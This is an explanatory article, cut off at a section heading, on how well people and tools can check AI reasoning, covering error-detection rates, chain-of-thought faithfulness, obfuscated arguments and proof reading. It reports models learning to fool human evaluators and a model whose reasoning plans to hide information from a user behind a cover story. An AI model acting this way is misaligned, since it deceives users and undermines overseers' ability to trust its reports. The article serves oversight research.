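# Which parts of AI reasoning people can check reliably, and which need tools

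## What it means to check an AI's reasoning

Checking an AI system's reasoning means deciding whether an argument, proof, program, chart or forecast it produced is right, and whether the reasons it gives are sound. Checkers work on one claim at a time, where a claim is a statement in the output that can be right or wrong on its own. A checker is a person, another AI or a tool that passes or flags claims. A tool is a program that follows a fixed rule and gives the same verdict every time, such as a calculator or a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language).

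Developers train models on people's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, needed only about 50,000 comparisons. Leike worked on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. People also rely on verdicts when they decide whether to ship code, cite a theorem or sign a contract. A wrong verdict on a contract does damage once, but a wrong verdict in training may teach the model to repeat the mistake in situations where people have approved it.

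There is also far more to check than there used to be. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call perhaps the biggest day in the subject's history. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. But long technical papers can take years to review, the mathematician Melissa Lee notes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A senior colleague of hers tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Programmers also have more to check. Anthropic's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

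### Three questions a checker may face

Checking an AI's answer can mean checking whether the conclusion is true, whether the argument supports it, or whether the reasoning shown actually produced the answer. Someone who settles one of these questions can easily and mistakenly assume that the others are settled too.

Some answers can be checked without examining the reasoning behind them. A reader can test a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, however the solver found it. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) recalls the mathematician George Pólya's half-joking advice to look at the equation until a solution occurs to you. Readers have to judge a research-level proof by its argument, because they cannot look up whether the theorem is true. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at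 ten research problems, OpenAI says correctness is hard to establish without expert review because each answer is an entire argument in a specialised field.

A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. OpenAI removed three papers over a sign error within days of the October release, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. The theorems in those papers may still be true, even though the proofs failed.

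Reading an AI's stated reasoning is not enough to establish whether that reasoning produced the answer, because a faithful record and a story made up afterwards may match word for word. For example, a model that screens loan applications might reject an applicant, citing a high ratio of debt to income, when the ratio is in fact high. If the model actually based its decision on the applicant's postcode, the conclusion may still be right and the stated argument sound, but the bank does not know how the model will treat the next applicant.

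Polished proofs, too, reveal little about how the model found the argument. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people working with the model wrote the manuscripts after it had found the arguments. A referee who passes such a manuscript has judged only whether the argument supports the theorem. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the October proofs come with a summary of the model's attempts, and they object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces".

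In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Most real judgments involve both. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. It is harder to find good reason to think this about an AI, so people have to rely more on evaluating the output.

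### Structure and detail

Suppose a town asks an AI what a footbridge over its river would cost. The AI estimates $2.0 million for steel (400 tonnes at $5,000 a tonne), $1.1 million for foundations and $1.9 million for labour. It explains that soft ground on one bank requires deeper piles, which raises the price. A 20% reserve for unexpected costs brings the total to $6 million.

The qualitative structure of this answer consists of the question it addresses, the factors it considers, whether each factor raises or lowers the cost, and which claims follow from which. The AI would commit a structural fault if it priced a road bridge instead of the bridge it was asked about, left out the foundations, or assumed that soft ground lowers the cost. The quantitative detail consists of exact values, signs, constants, counts, probabilities and calculations. Using an outdated steel price or adding the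 figures incorrectly would be a fault of detail.

The sign in front of a term is a detail, but it sets the direction of a factor, which is part of the structure. A minus sign in the wrong cell of the spreadsheet would make soft ground count as a saving, and the explanation would still read the same. A reader who approves the structure has approved only what the prose describes, and the calculation may be structured differently. In the three papers that OpenAI removed, one wrong sign invalidated whole arguments.

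Still, the distinction is useful. A popular hypothesis is that people should judge structure and tools should judge detail. This resembles the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people are better at choosing which factors matter than at combining them. Dividing the work this way makes sense only if people beat the available alternatives on structure and tools beat people on detail. The hypothesis conflates that with a claim about people alone, that they catch a larger share of structural faults than of numerical ones. A person who catches 60% of structural faults and 40% of numerical ones should hand over both jobs if another checker catches 80% of each and raises no more false alarms.

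Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving readers texts with planted structural and numerical errors of similar importance. If readers missed the structural errors as often as the numerical ones, the supposed human strength would not exist. If they caught structural errors only by also objecting to a lot of sound work, that would count against the hypothesis almost as much.

The hypothesis could also be wrong about what tools can check. A calculator can confirm that 400 times 5,000 is 2 million, but not that the bridge needs 400 tonnes of steel; somebody has to find the drawings to check that. And a proof assistant checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which is a matter of structure. If there are many faults of detail that no tool can catch, or many structural faults that tools can catch, the proposed rule sends them to the wrong checker.

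### What a pass is worth

Comparing checkers requires two rates. The detection rate, d, is the share of faulty claims that a checker flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound claims that it flags. Neither means much without the other, because a checker that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. A third number, p, is the chance that a claim is wrong before anyone has checked it, and it describes the material rather than the checker.

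Let p be 20%, d 70% and f 15%, and let the checker go through 1,000 claims. Of the 200 faulty ones the checker flags 140 and passes 60. Of the 800 sound ones the checker flags 120 and passes 680. So 740 claims pass, and 60 of those, about 8%, are wrong. In general, the chance that a passed claim is still wrong is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all claims that are faulty but pass the check. The denominator is the share of all claims that pass the check, whether faulty or sound.

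A fall from 20% to 8% is useful, but "reviewed by a human" describes every row of the following table equally well.

| Chance of error before review (p) | Detection rate (d) | False-alarm rate (f) | Chance that a passed claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 70% | 15% | 8.1% |
| 20% | 30% | 15% | 17.1% |
| 20% | 15% | 15% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 70% | 15% | 26.1% |

Where d equals f, the review doesn't reduce the risk that a passed claim is wrong, because the checker flags faulty and sound claims at the same rate. The checker may still look diligent, having flagged 150 claims in every 1,000. In the last row, the checker is competent but the material is poor, so a passed claim there is more likely to be wrong than an unreviewed claim in the rows above.

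The risk of error grows when a conclusion depends on many claims. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true, and each has passed a check but still has an independent 8% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is only about 43%.

The same arithmetic applies to training. In the worked example, the reviewer approves 60 faulty claims along with the 680 sound ones, and rejects 120 sound claims. A model trained on those verdicts learns partly what is true and partly what gets past the reviewer. As it gets better at getting faulty claims past the reviewer, the detection rate d falls. Leike, though optimistic, expected in 2022 that models would eventually learn to fool their human evaluators. A detection rate measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's.

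Agreement among reviewers can't stand in for d either, because people with the same blind spot miss the same faults. Leike puts agreement between labelers on OpenAI's tasks at around 70 to 80%, but that figure doesn't measure how many faults they find. To measure d, somebody has to know where the faults are. In a recorded talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike recommends planting a subtle flaw in a real answer and showing each evaluator either the original or the flawed version without saying which. The share of planted flaws that the evaluators find is an estimate of d. Their objections to the originals give only a rough estimate of f, because the originals may have faults of their own. An audience member pointed out that evaluators might learn to recognise tampering instead of error. Leike agreed, and added that flaws planted by people may be too easy to find.

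### Is checking easier than producing?

The detection rate one should expect depends partly on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it, which has long been disputed. One view is that it generally is. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve and little time to check. Leike extends the principle to sport, where spectators can tell who is playing well, to smartphones, and to research. His figures for research come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and its four reviews take perhaps twelve hours in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. However, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement on which papers to accept doesn't show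 that reviewers found the errors in them.

The other side replies that the familiar examples are a biased sample, because people think of puzzles, and puzzles are problems whose solutions are easy to check. By contrast, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* presents the difficulty of checking as its author's main disagreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who, on the author's reading, thinks verification is generally easy. Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Code that may contain a hidden trap is also hard to check, because the reviewer cannot safely run it to see what happens, and rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding the trap.

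According to Carlsmith, how reliably people can evaluate work depends on what they can check their judgments against. Some work can be measured by a number that goes up or down. In the natural sciences and mathematics, experiments or formal methods can correct mistaken judgments, and people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. In philosophy, futurism and much of political debate, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no later result corrects them. Disagreement in these fields is wide and persistent, so Carlsmith trusts human evaluation less there. For example, the town can eventually check the $6 million estimate for the footbridge against the final bill, but the bill won't settle whether the town should have wanted a footbridge.

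This kind of difficulty is different from simply taking a lot of work to check. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, and a reader's comment on it separates out the tasks that only take a lot of work to check. Most of the October proofs seem to belong in that group. Refereeing them may take years, but each proof is either correct or not, and there is an accepted way to find out.

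In practice, a person checks what a machine produces, so the time that person needs should be compared with the machine's time. People in this dispute also tend to compare it with the time the same person would need to find the proof. A mathematician may well need less time to referee one of the October papers than to discover its proof, and still need far more than the model's three hours. Leike makes a similar point about difficulty. AI progress lets models do harder tasks, but it does not raise the level of difficulty that people can reliably evaluate unaided. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he writes that people can still read and understand what models produce, but he expects that to stop being true on many tasks. He also reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no crisp test of success, although his team spent a good part of 2025 on them.

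## Reading an AI's written reasoning for errors

Many AI models write out step-by-step reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer, which gives a checker more to examine than the answer alone. Most users don't see all of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary. A reader can check whether the argument in a summary, or in an explanation the model wrote afterwards, supports its conclusion in the same way as with the full text. Finding out whether the argument produced the conclusion takes other methods.

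### A procedure for one argument

Suppose a town council asks an AI whether its next bus should be electric. It supplies a fact sheet from the bus company. The route is 180 km a day, and the electric bus can go 220 km on a full charge. It costs $150,000 more than a diesel bus, but its energy costs $14,000 a year instead of $38,000. The AI replies:

> The electric bus can go 220 km on a charge and the route is only 180 km a day, so it will never need to recharge during the day. It saves $24,000 a year in energy, which pays back the extra $150,000 in just over six years. The manufacturer guarantees the battery for ten years. The lunchtime recharge will fit into the driver's break. The council should buy the electric bus.

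The reader first splits the text into claims, each small enough that it can't be partly right and partly wrong. One sentence may contain several claims. Next to each claim, the reader notes which other claims it depends on.

1. The bus can go 220 km on a charge.
2. The route is 180 km a day.
3. The bus will never need to recharge during the day. (Rests on 1 and 2.)
4. The bus saves $24,000 a year in energy.
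5. It costs $150,000 more than a diesel bus.
6. The saving pays back the extra cost in just over six years. (Rests on 4 and 5.)
7. The manufacturer guarantees the battery for ten years.
8. The lunchtime recharge will fit into the driver's break.
9. The council should buy the electric bus. (Rests on 3, 6 and 7.)

Then the reader looks for contradictions. Claim 8 assumes a recharge that claim 3 rules out. The reader can't tell from the text alone which claim is wrong, but the recommendation depends on claim 3, so the council needs to find out.

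The next step is to compare the facts with their source. Claims 1, 2 and 5 match the fact sheet, and a calculator confirms claims 4 and 6. The battery guarantee isn't on the sheet. It may exist, but the AI had no visible basis for claiming it, so somebody should ask the manufacturer.

Finally, the reader puts the text aside and lists what a sound argument for buying the bus would need. The list might include the bus's range in winter, when heating uses part of the charge, and the price of a charger. The AI mentions neither. If a charger costs $60,000, the payback time rises from 6.25 years to 8.75. Rereading the nine claims would not have revealed these omissions, because all the sums in them are correct.

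Some evidence suggests that laying an argument out in this way helps. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 undergraduates check short AI solutions to school maths problems. Students who read ordinary text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and found the faulty step 66.1% of the time. Students who saw the steps as a graph, with lines showing which result fed into which, scored 85.6% and 85.2%. A third layout, which showed the text one step at a time and marked each quantity in its own colour, produced scores of 80.6% and 79.3%, a difference from the graph that was not statistically significant. Splitting the text into steps may therefore account for most of the improvement, although both layouts also put a summary of the problem beside the solution, which could have helped.

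Nine of the ten solutions each student saw in the experiment were faulty, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about false alarms. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time taken, which looks like a copying mistake.

### How many errors readers catch

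In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice different kinds of error in an AI's reasoning. They recruited 800 Americans who do small online tasks for pay and showed each one a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a single explanation by an AI. The AI reasoned step by step about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and gave a verdict.

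Park and colleagues started from explanations that an AI reviewer and two human annotators had checked for errors. They left some intact and planted one error in each of the others. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to deny something the explanation relied on. For an invented fact, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Each worker said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

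The last column of the table applies the formula for what a pass is worth, assuming that 20% of all the explanations people read contained the error in question.

| Planted error | Share of explanations flagged | Chance that a passed explanation has the error |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 8.4% |
| Invented fact | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 15.2% |
| None | 15.5% | |

A pass from one of these readers cuts the risk of a contradiction by more than half, but cuts the risk of an omission by only a quarter, from 20% to about 15%.

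Even these detection rates may be too high, because a worker could answer yes because of something other than the planted error. When there was no planted error, 15.5% still answered yes. If workers who missed the planted error also answered yes at that rate, only about 28% noticed the omission and about 63% noticed the contradiction.

Contradictions and omissions are both structural faults, since one concerns how claims bear on each other and the other concerns which considerations the argument includes. Readers did best on one and worst on the other, which doesn't fit the idea that people are good at judging structure. Park and colleagues planted no numerical errors, so their experiment can't show whether people are worse at judging detail. But it suggests that "structure" is too broad a category for deciding what to give a human checker.

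Omissions are probably hard to see because there is nothing on the page to object to. Readers can point to two sentences that contradict each other, but they can easily fill in a missing premise without noticing. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. They may sometimes be right, in which case accepting the explanation was not a mistake. Still, when Park and colleagues examined explanations by six AI models without planting any errors, omissions were also the most common fault.

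Asking specifically about omissions seems to help, at least when the checker is an AI. When asked a general question about errors, an AI reviewer found 31% of the planted omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations. When Park and colleagues gave it definitions of the three kinds of error, it found 79% of the omissions and still flagged 20% of the sound explanations. Telling it to look for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but it then flagged half of the sound explanations. A person who lists what an argument needs may also flag sound arguments, since almost any argument leaves something out. It makes sense to ask whether each missing item could change the conclusion, as the price of the charger could. Park and colleagues did not test whether such prompts help people.

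### Tone and agreement

The experiment also varied how sure the AI sounded. Some explanations used words such as "definitely" and "clear", some used "might" and "perhaps", and others were neutral. Workers flagged 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed with the wording.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. Workers flagged about 58% of the faulty explanations, so the average flagging rates are too low to cover only those and must include sound explanations too. Part of the drop in flagging could therefore be a fall in false alarms. Either way, it helps to strike out words that express certainty before judging a claim, because those words add no evidence.

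Whether the reader likes the verdict matters more. Park and colleagues took their scenarios from a collection in which each one has an agreed moral label. They gave half of the explanations a verdict that matched the label and half a verdict that didn't. Average agreement with sound explanations was 5.86 out of 7 when the verdict matched and 2.54 when it didn't.

| | Flagged when the verdict matched the label | Flagged when it did not |
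|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented fact | 51% | 78% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |

Readers caught many more planted errors when they disliked the conclusion, but they also flagged far more explanations that had none. The gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is 51 points in one column and 55 in the other for contradictions, and 27 and 21 for omissions. So disliking the conclusion mostly made readers more willing to object, and did little to help them tell faulty reasoning from sound reasoning.

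Some of those false alarms may have been real errors. If an argument leads to a verdict that most people reject, there may well be something wrong with it, even if annotators found no contradiction, invention or gap. A reader who dislikes a conclusion has a reason to check the argument harder, but still has to find the fault. It is worth checking arguments for conclusions one likes just as hard, because readers missed 45% of the contradictions in them.

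Palod and colleagues studied readers who can follow the subject but can't solve the problem. They showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers rejected 47% of the wrong ones and 39% of the right ones. Those who also saw the AI's full reasoning rejected 45% of the wrong answers and 24% of the right ones.

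Palod and colleagues seem too harsh in describing such reasoning as persuasive but not informative, because nearly all of the increase in acceptance was for right answers. But the reasoning didn't help people catch wrong answers. Participants did slightly better at this with a text that argued both for and against the answer, rejecting 53% of the wrong answers and 32% of the right ones. Each group had only 25 people, so a difference of six or eight points could easily be chance.

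We can't assume that these rates hold for expert reviewers. The workers in Park and colleagues' study had no stated expertise, saw one explanation each and answered one yes/no question about it. Moral scenarios also lack firm answers that a reader could use to test the reasoning. A trained reader who follows a procedure to check a technical argument might do much better, or might miss other things. The ranking of errors by difficulty is more likely to hold than the percentages, since the AI reviewers also found omissions hardest when asked the same general question.

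### Which step led to which

A reader who understands a model's written argument may think they also understand how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a small part of that understanding. They gave 80 university graduates 50 multiple-choice questions about the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on school maths problems. Each question highlighted a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to say which of the four had influenced the target.

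Participants chose the right answer 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. Neither a technical education nor spending longer on a question made a difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

Levy and colleagues produced the answer key with a removal test. They deleted one earlier sentence from the model's reasoning, left everything else in place, and had the model write the target sentence again. They switched off the randomness in the model's output, so any change had to come from the deletion. If the new sentence clearly differed in meaning from the old one, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

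This experiment is clean, but it can measure something far from what a supervisor wants to know. In one problem, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each and pays 60% of the price for every second glass. The model correctly arrives at $64 and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" The most common answer was that this sentence depended on the calculation of the discounted price. According to the answer key, it depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model stated the total instead of pausing to check. To check whether $64 is right, a supervisor needs the discounted price and can ignore the opening words.

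Repetition causes a related problem. In a puzzle about sheep, most participants picked the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, a fact the solution requires. Deleting that sentence changed nothing, presumably because the model restated the fact a few lines later, so the key counts the sentence as having no influence.

Levy and colleagues' result concerns how the model produced the text, so it doesn't show that people can't follow an AI's argument. A stated reason can be true and relevant even if something else decided the answer, as when the loan application was rejected because of a postcode.

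A supervisor who does want to know the cause usually cares more about the model's final answer than about the wording of its next sentence. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each reasoning step influenced the answer. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step, had the model complete it 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step mattered if including it sharply changed this share.

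In one geometry problem, the model wrote two very similar sentences, at different points, saying that it might have made an error. One had no effect, but the other led the model to find a wrong sign and raised its chance of reaching its final, correct answer from about 52% to 94%. For the small model that Du and colleagues studied most closely, only about 2% of steps mattered in this sense. AI judges that read the text were poor at identifying these steps. Judges that Du and colleagues trained for the task did much better on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but were still poor on reasoning that ended in a right one.

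Du and colleagues also explain why a step can be essential to the logic and still have no measured influence. If the model would almost certainly have worked out the same thing anyway, writing it down doesn't change the final answer. Readers who are checking the argument should still examine such a step closely, but it won't show them where the model's answer was settled. To find that point, they will probably need to rerun the model.

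### Signs of what a model intends

Written reasoning can still reveal what a model is trying to do. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a case in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was hiding information from the user, planned a cover story and expressed satisfaction with the result. A reader can see that this calls for an investigation without running a removal test. In another case from the paper, a model that was also concealing something described this as offering "a different perspective", which a reader could easily have taken at face value.

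An explicit plan to deceive in an AI's written reasoning is strong evidence of deception, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of honesty. One way to catch deception without a stated plan is to compare the reasoning with the final answer. If a fact bears on the user's question and appears only in the reasoning, the answer has an omission, even if the model describes leaving it out in innocent terms. This check requires the full reasoning, since a summary may leave out the same fact.

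How much a reader can learn from written reasoning also depends on the task. Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that the reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. When the model doesn't need it, the text may have little to do with how the model got there. In one experiment, they gave a small model stories in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong, and added a hint that the narrator was not. The model's verdict agreed with the hint 95% of the time. At least one step changed the likely verdict in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% of responses with it. In the other 85% of responses with the hint, the verdict was more or less settled before the model began its argument, so the argument couldn't be why the model gave that verdict.

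In more extreme cases, researchers have trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still got accurate answers. *State over Tokens* (2025), a later paper from the group that devised the removal test, cites these experiments. It calls ordinary written reasoning a plausible explanation, because it lays out a valid way to reach the answer, but argues that it doesn't reliably show how the model reached it.

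### Why long arguments are harder

Splitting a text into claims works well for nine claims about a bus, but much less well for longer texts. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion needs all of them. The chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument therefore has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error, even though a reader who checks a single step will almost always find it correct.

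A careful reader improves on this, but not by enough. Suppose a reader catches 69% of the faulty steps and flags 15.5% of the sound ones, the rates Park and colleagues measured for contradictions in whole explanations. Even if the reader fixes every fault they find, at least one error remains in about 27% of arguments. If the errors are omissions, which readers detect 39.4% of the time, that figure rises to about 45%. The reader also raises around 15 false alarms per argument that somebody has to investigate, while finding on average less than one real error.

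Contradictions also become harder to check for as the reasoning gets longer, because any two claims could conflict. Nine claims form 36 pairs, and 100 claims form 4,950. The models that Du and colleagues studied wrote dozens of steps, sometimes more than 100, when they answered directly. They wrote hundreds, sometimes more than 1,000, in a mode where they reason at length before answering.

Some errors in an AI's written reasoning do no damage, because models often catch their own mistakes and the conclusion may not depend on the faulty step. For a long text, it helps to work backwards from the conclusion and check only the claims it rests on. The conclusion's reliability then depends on how many steps it needs and whether more than one argument supports it. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, two separate 50-step arguments, either of which would be enough to support the conclusion,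 both fail about 16% of the time, compared with 63% for a single 100-step chain. This assumes that the two arguments don't share a mistake, which is hard to be sure of when the same model wrote both.

### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes a reader has good reason to think a conclusion is wrong and still can't find the faulty step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In the experiments it describes, people argued for right and wrong answers to physics questions in front of a human judge. The person defending the wrong answer could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

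The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Standard tests show that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is extremely hard. A dishonest arguer picks some value X, claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X, and concludes that it can't be factored. An expert knows that the conclusion is false, so at least one of the claims must be false, but can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors lie. If the arguer divides the range into thousands of smaller ones and claims that each contains no factor, nearly every claim is true, and the expert can say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

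Barnes and Christiano admit that this example is too easy to see through, because a reader could learn to distrust arguments that depend on an infeasible search. Their physics arguments have no such giveaway. In the general recipe they describe for making these arguments, the arguer starts with the answer to be defended and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The arguer asserts the claim, argues that it implies the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the arguer is either defending something true or has many substantial false claims to build on. The arguer never needs to know which claims are false, so questioning them about their weakest step may not help, because they don't know where it is.

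A reader who rejects every long argument in which one bad step could ruin the conclusion will often reject honest arguments too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for the same sort of physics question, one had around 30 claims and was less than half complete. For the honest side to win, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. A critic can also say of either an honest or a dishonest argument that there must be a mistake in it somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps of the dishonest argument will almost certainly find them all correct, just as they would be in the honest one.

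Barnes and Christiano give examples but don't measure a rate, so it's unclear how often this would happen with an AI that isn't trying to mislead anyone. The problem doesn't require intent, though, because training that rewards arguments a reader accepts could favour ones whose mistakes are hard to locate, whether or not the model represents them as mistakes.

A reader who has checked every step they can and found nothing wrong therefore still doesn't have sufficient reason to accept a long argument. They can ask for a shorter one, a second line of support, or a prediction that can be tested without the argument. Debate between AIs is a proposed remedy, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) give rules that avoid the problem in theory for questions that split into sufficiently stable parts. Barnes and Christiano think that,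 without such a remedy, people can trust only arguments short enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind. An expert may have good grounds for being 90% confident in an answer, based on long experience with similar problems, but be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

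## Judging a mathematical proof by reading it

Mathematicians have accepted proofs by reading them for centuries, even though one bad step in a long argument can ruin the conclusion. They can't check every inference on the page because authors leave out most of them and expect readers to supply them. A proof with every step written down would be too long to follow. Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, draws on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, and notes that the omitted steps may contain serious errors. A reader therefore has to judge both the steps on the page and whether the missing ones are routine.

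### What mathematicians say they do, and what their eyes do

Some of the mathematicians Weber (2008) interviewed said they first read the whole proof for its main idea, then went back for the details. Reading line by line is slower. At each line the reader decides whether it needs a justification, works out any unstated justification, and judges whether it holds. A reader who can't see why a line follows may try a few examples instead. Readers also rely on the author's reputation or on earlier readers. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, argue that examples and authority sometimes make mathematicians very confident of a result, and that reading a proof sometimes doesn't fully convince them.

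Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, compared mathematicians' descriptions of how they read proofs with how they actually read them. They recorded the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University as they judged six short proofs. Someone who skims a proof first should reach its last line early, but on average the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, and the students two thirds of the way through. One mathematician said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed no such scan.

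The length of the proofs probably doesn't explain the lack of skimming, because Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked experts' eye movements as they read whole research papers and again found no evidence of it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in eye movements between readers' attempts to understand a proof and their attempts to check one. It therefore seems unlikely that mathematicians who report skimming are describing only how they read for understanding. They may be wrong about their own habits, or may mean something else by skimming. Eye-tracking can't rule out that a reader looking at line three is thinking about the plan of the whole proof.

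The mathematicians moved their eyes from one line to another about 50% more often than the students, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the one proof that Inglis and Alcock analysed in depth, the mathematicians did this most where a line needed a reason that wasn't stated. Both groups spent about the same number of minutes on formulae, but this was 55% of the students' time and 45% of the mathematicians', because the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which express most of the logic. If experts are good at judging structure, they may do it by testing many small links rather than by surveying the whole argument.

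### A wrong sign and a missing reason

A proof can have a good plan and fail on a detail:

> **Claim.** x² − 6x + 8 is positive for every number x.
> **Proof.** Completing the square gives x² − 6x + 8 = (x − 3)² + 1. A square is never negative, so the expression is always at least 1.

The method is standard, and it would work for x² − 6x + 10. But (x − 3)² equals x² − 6x + 9, so the last term should be −1. The claim is false, because the expression equals −1 when x is 3.

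A reader who tries examples can miss the error by testing only the claim. The values 0, 1, 5 and 10 give 8, 3, 3 and 48, all positive, because the expression is negative only between 2 and 4. Testing the equation in the proof exposes the error at any value. When x is 0, for example, the left side is 8 and the right side is 10.

The next proof, which paraphrases one that Inglis and Alcock used, has the opposite problem:

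> **Claim.** Infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4.
> **Proof.** Suppose there are only finitely many. Multiply them all together and add 4. The result also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and any such number has a prime factor that does too. But none of these primes divides the result, since each divides the product but not 4. This is a contradiction.

The claim is true and the arithmetic is correct, but the proof wrongly asserts, without giving a reason, that any number of that kind has a prime factor of the same kind. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. Redoing the calculations won't reveal this error. The reader has to notice that the assertion needs a reason, and then look for one or try a few numbers.

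All 12 mathematicians rejected this proof, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it. The table gives the verdicts on all six.

| What was wrong or open to dispute | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent logic and a wrong coefficient | 12 | 9 |
| Assumes what it sets out to prove | 12 | 7 |
| False key step (the proof above) | 12 | 10 |
| Sound idea, untidily written | 5 | 7 |
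| Key step true but given no reason | 7 | 14 |
| Definitions and limits left unstated | 6 | 7 |

The first three proofs in the table have clear mistakes. The students flagged them 48% of the time and flagged the sound but untidy proof 39% of the time, so a rejection from one of these students was very weak evidence of a mistake. Students also did poorly in other studies. Weber cites an experiment in which six of 13 undergraduates rejected a flawed proof, only two of them for a legitimate reason. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (van Bommel, 2018) describes a course in which students reviewed each other's work and passed 38% of the 52 incorrect drafts.

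Students often miss a break in a proof's logic even when they study the formulae at length. Mathematicians caught every such break in the six proofs here, which were about ten lines or shorter. We don't know whether they are as good at catching a wrong sign, because none of the proofs had an algebra error as its only clear fault. The first proof in the table has a wrong coefficient, but its logic is so broken that a reader could reject it without noticing the algebra. These results therefore support only the structural half of the popular hypothesis about structure and detail, and only for experts reading short proofs. Testing the other half would require planting both kinds of error in proofs and giving them to experts.

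### Do mathematicians disagree about errors or about gaps?

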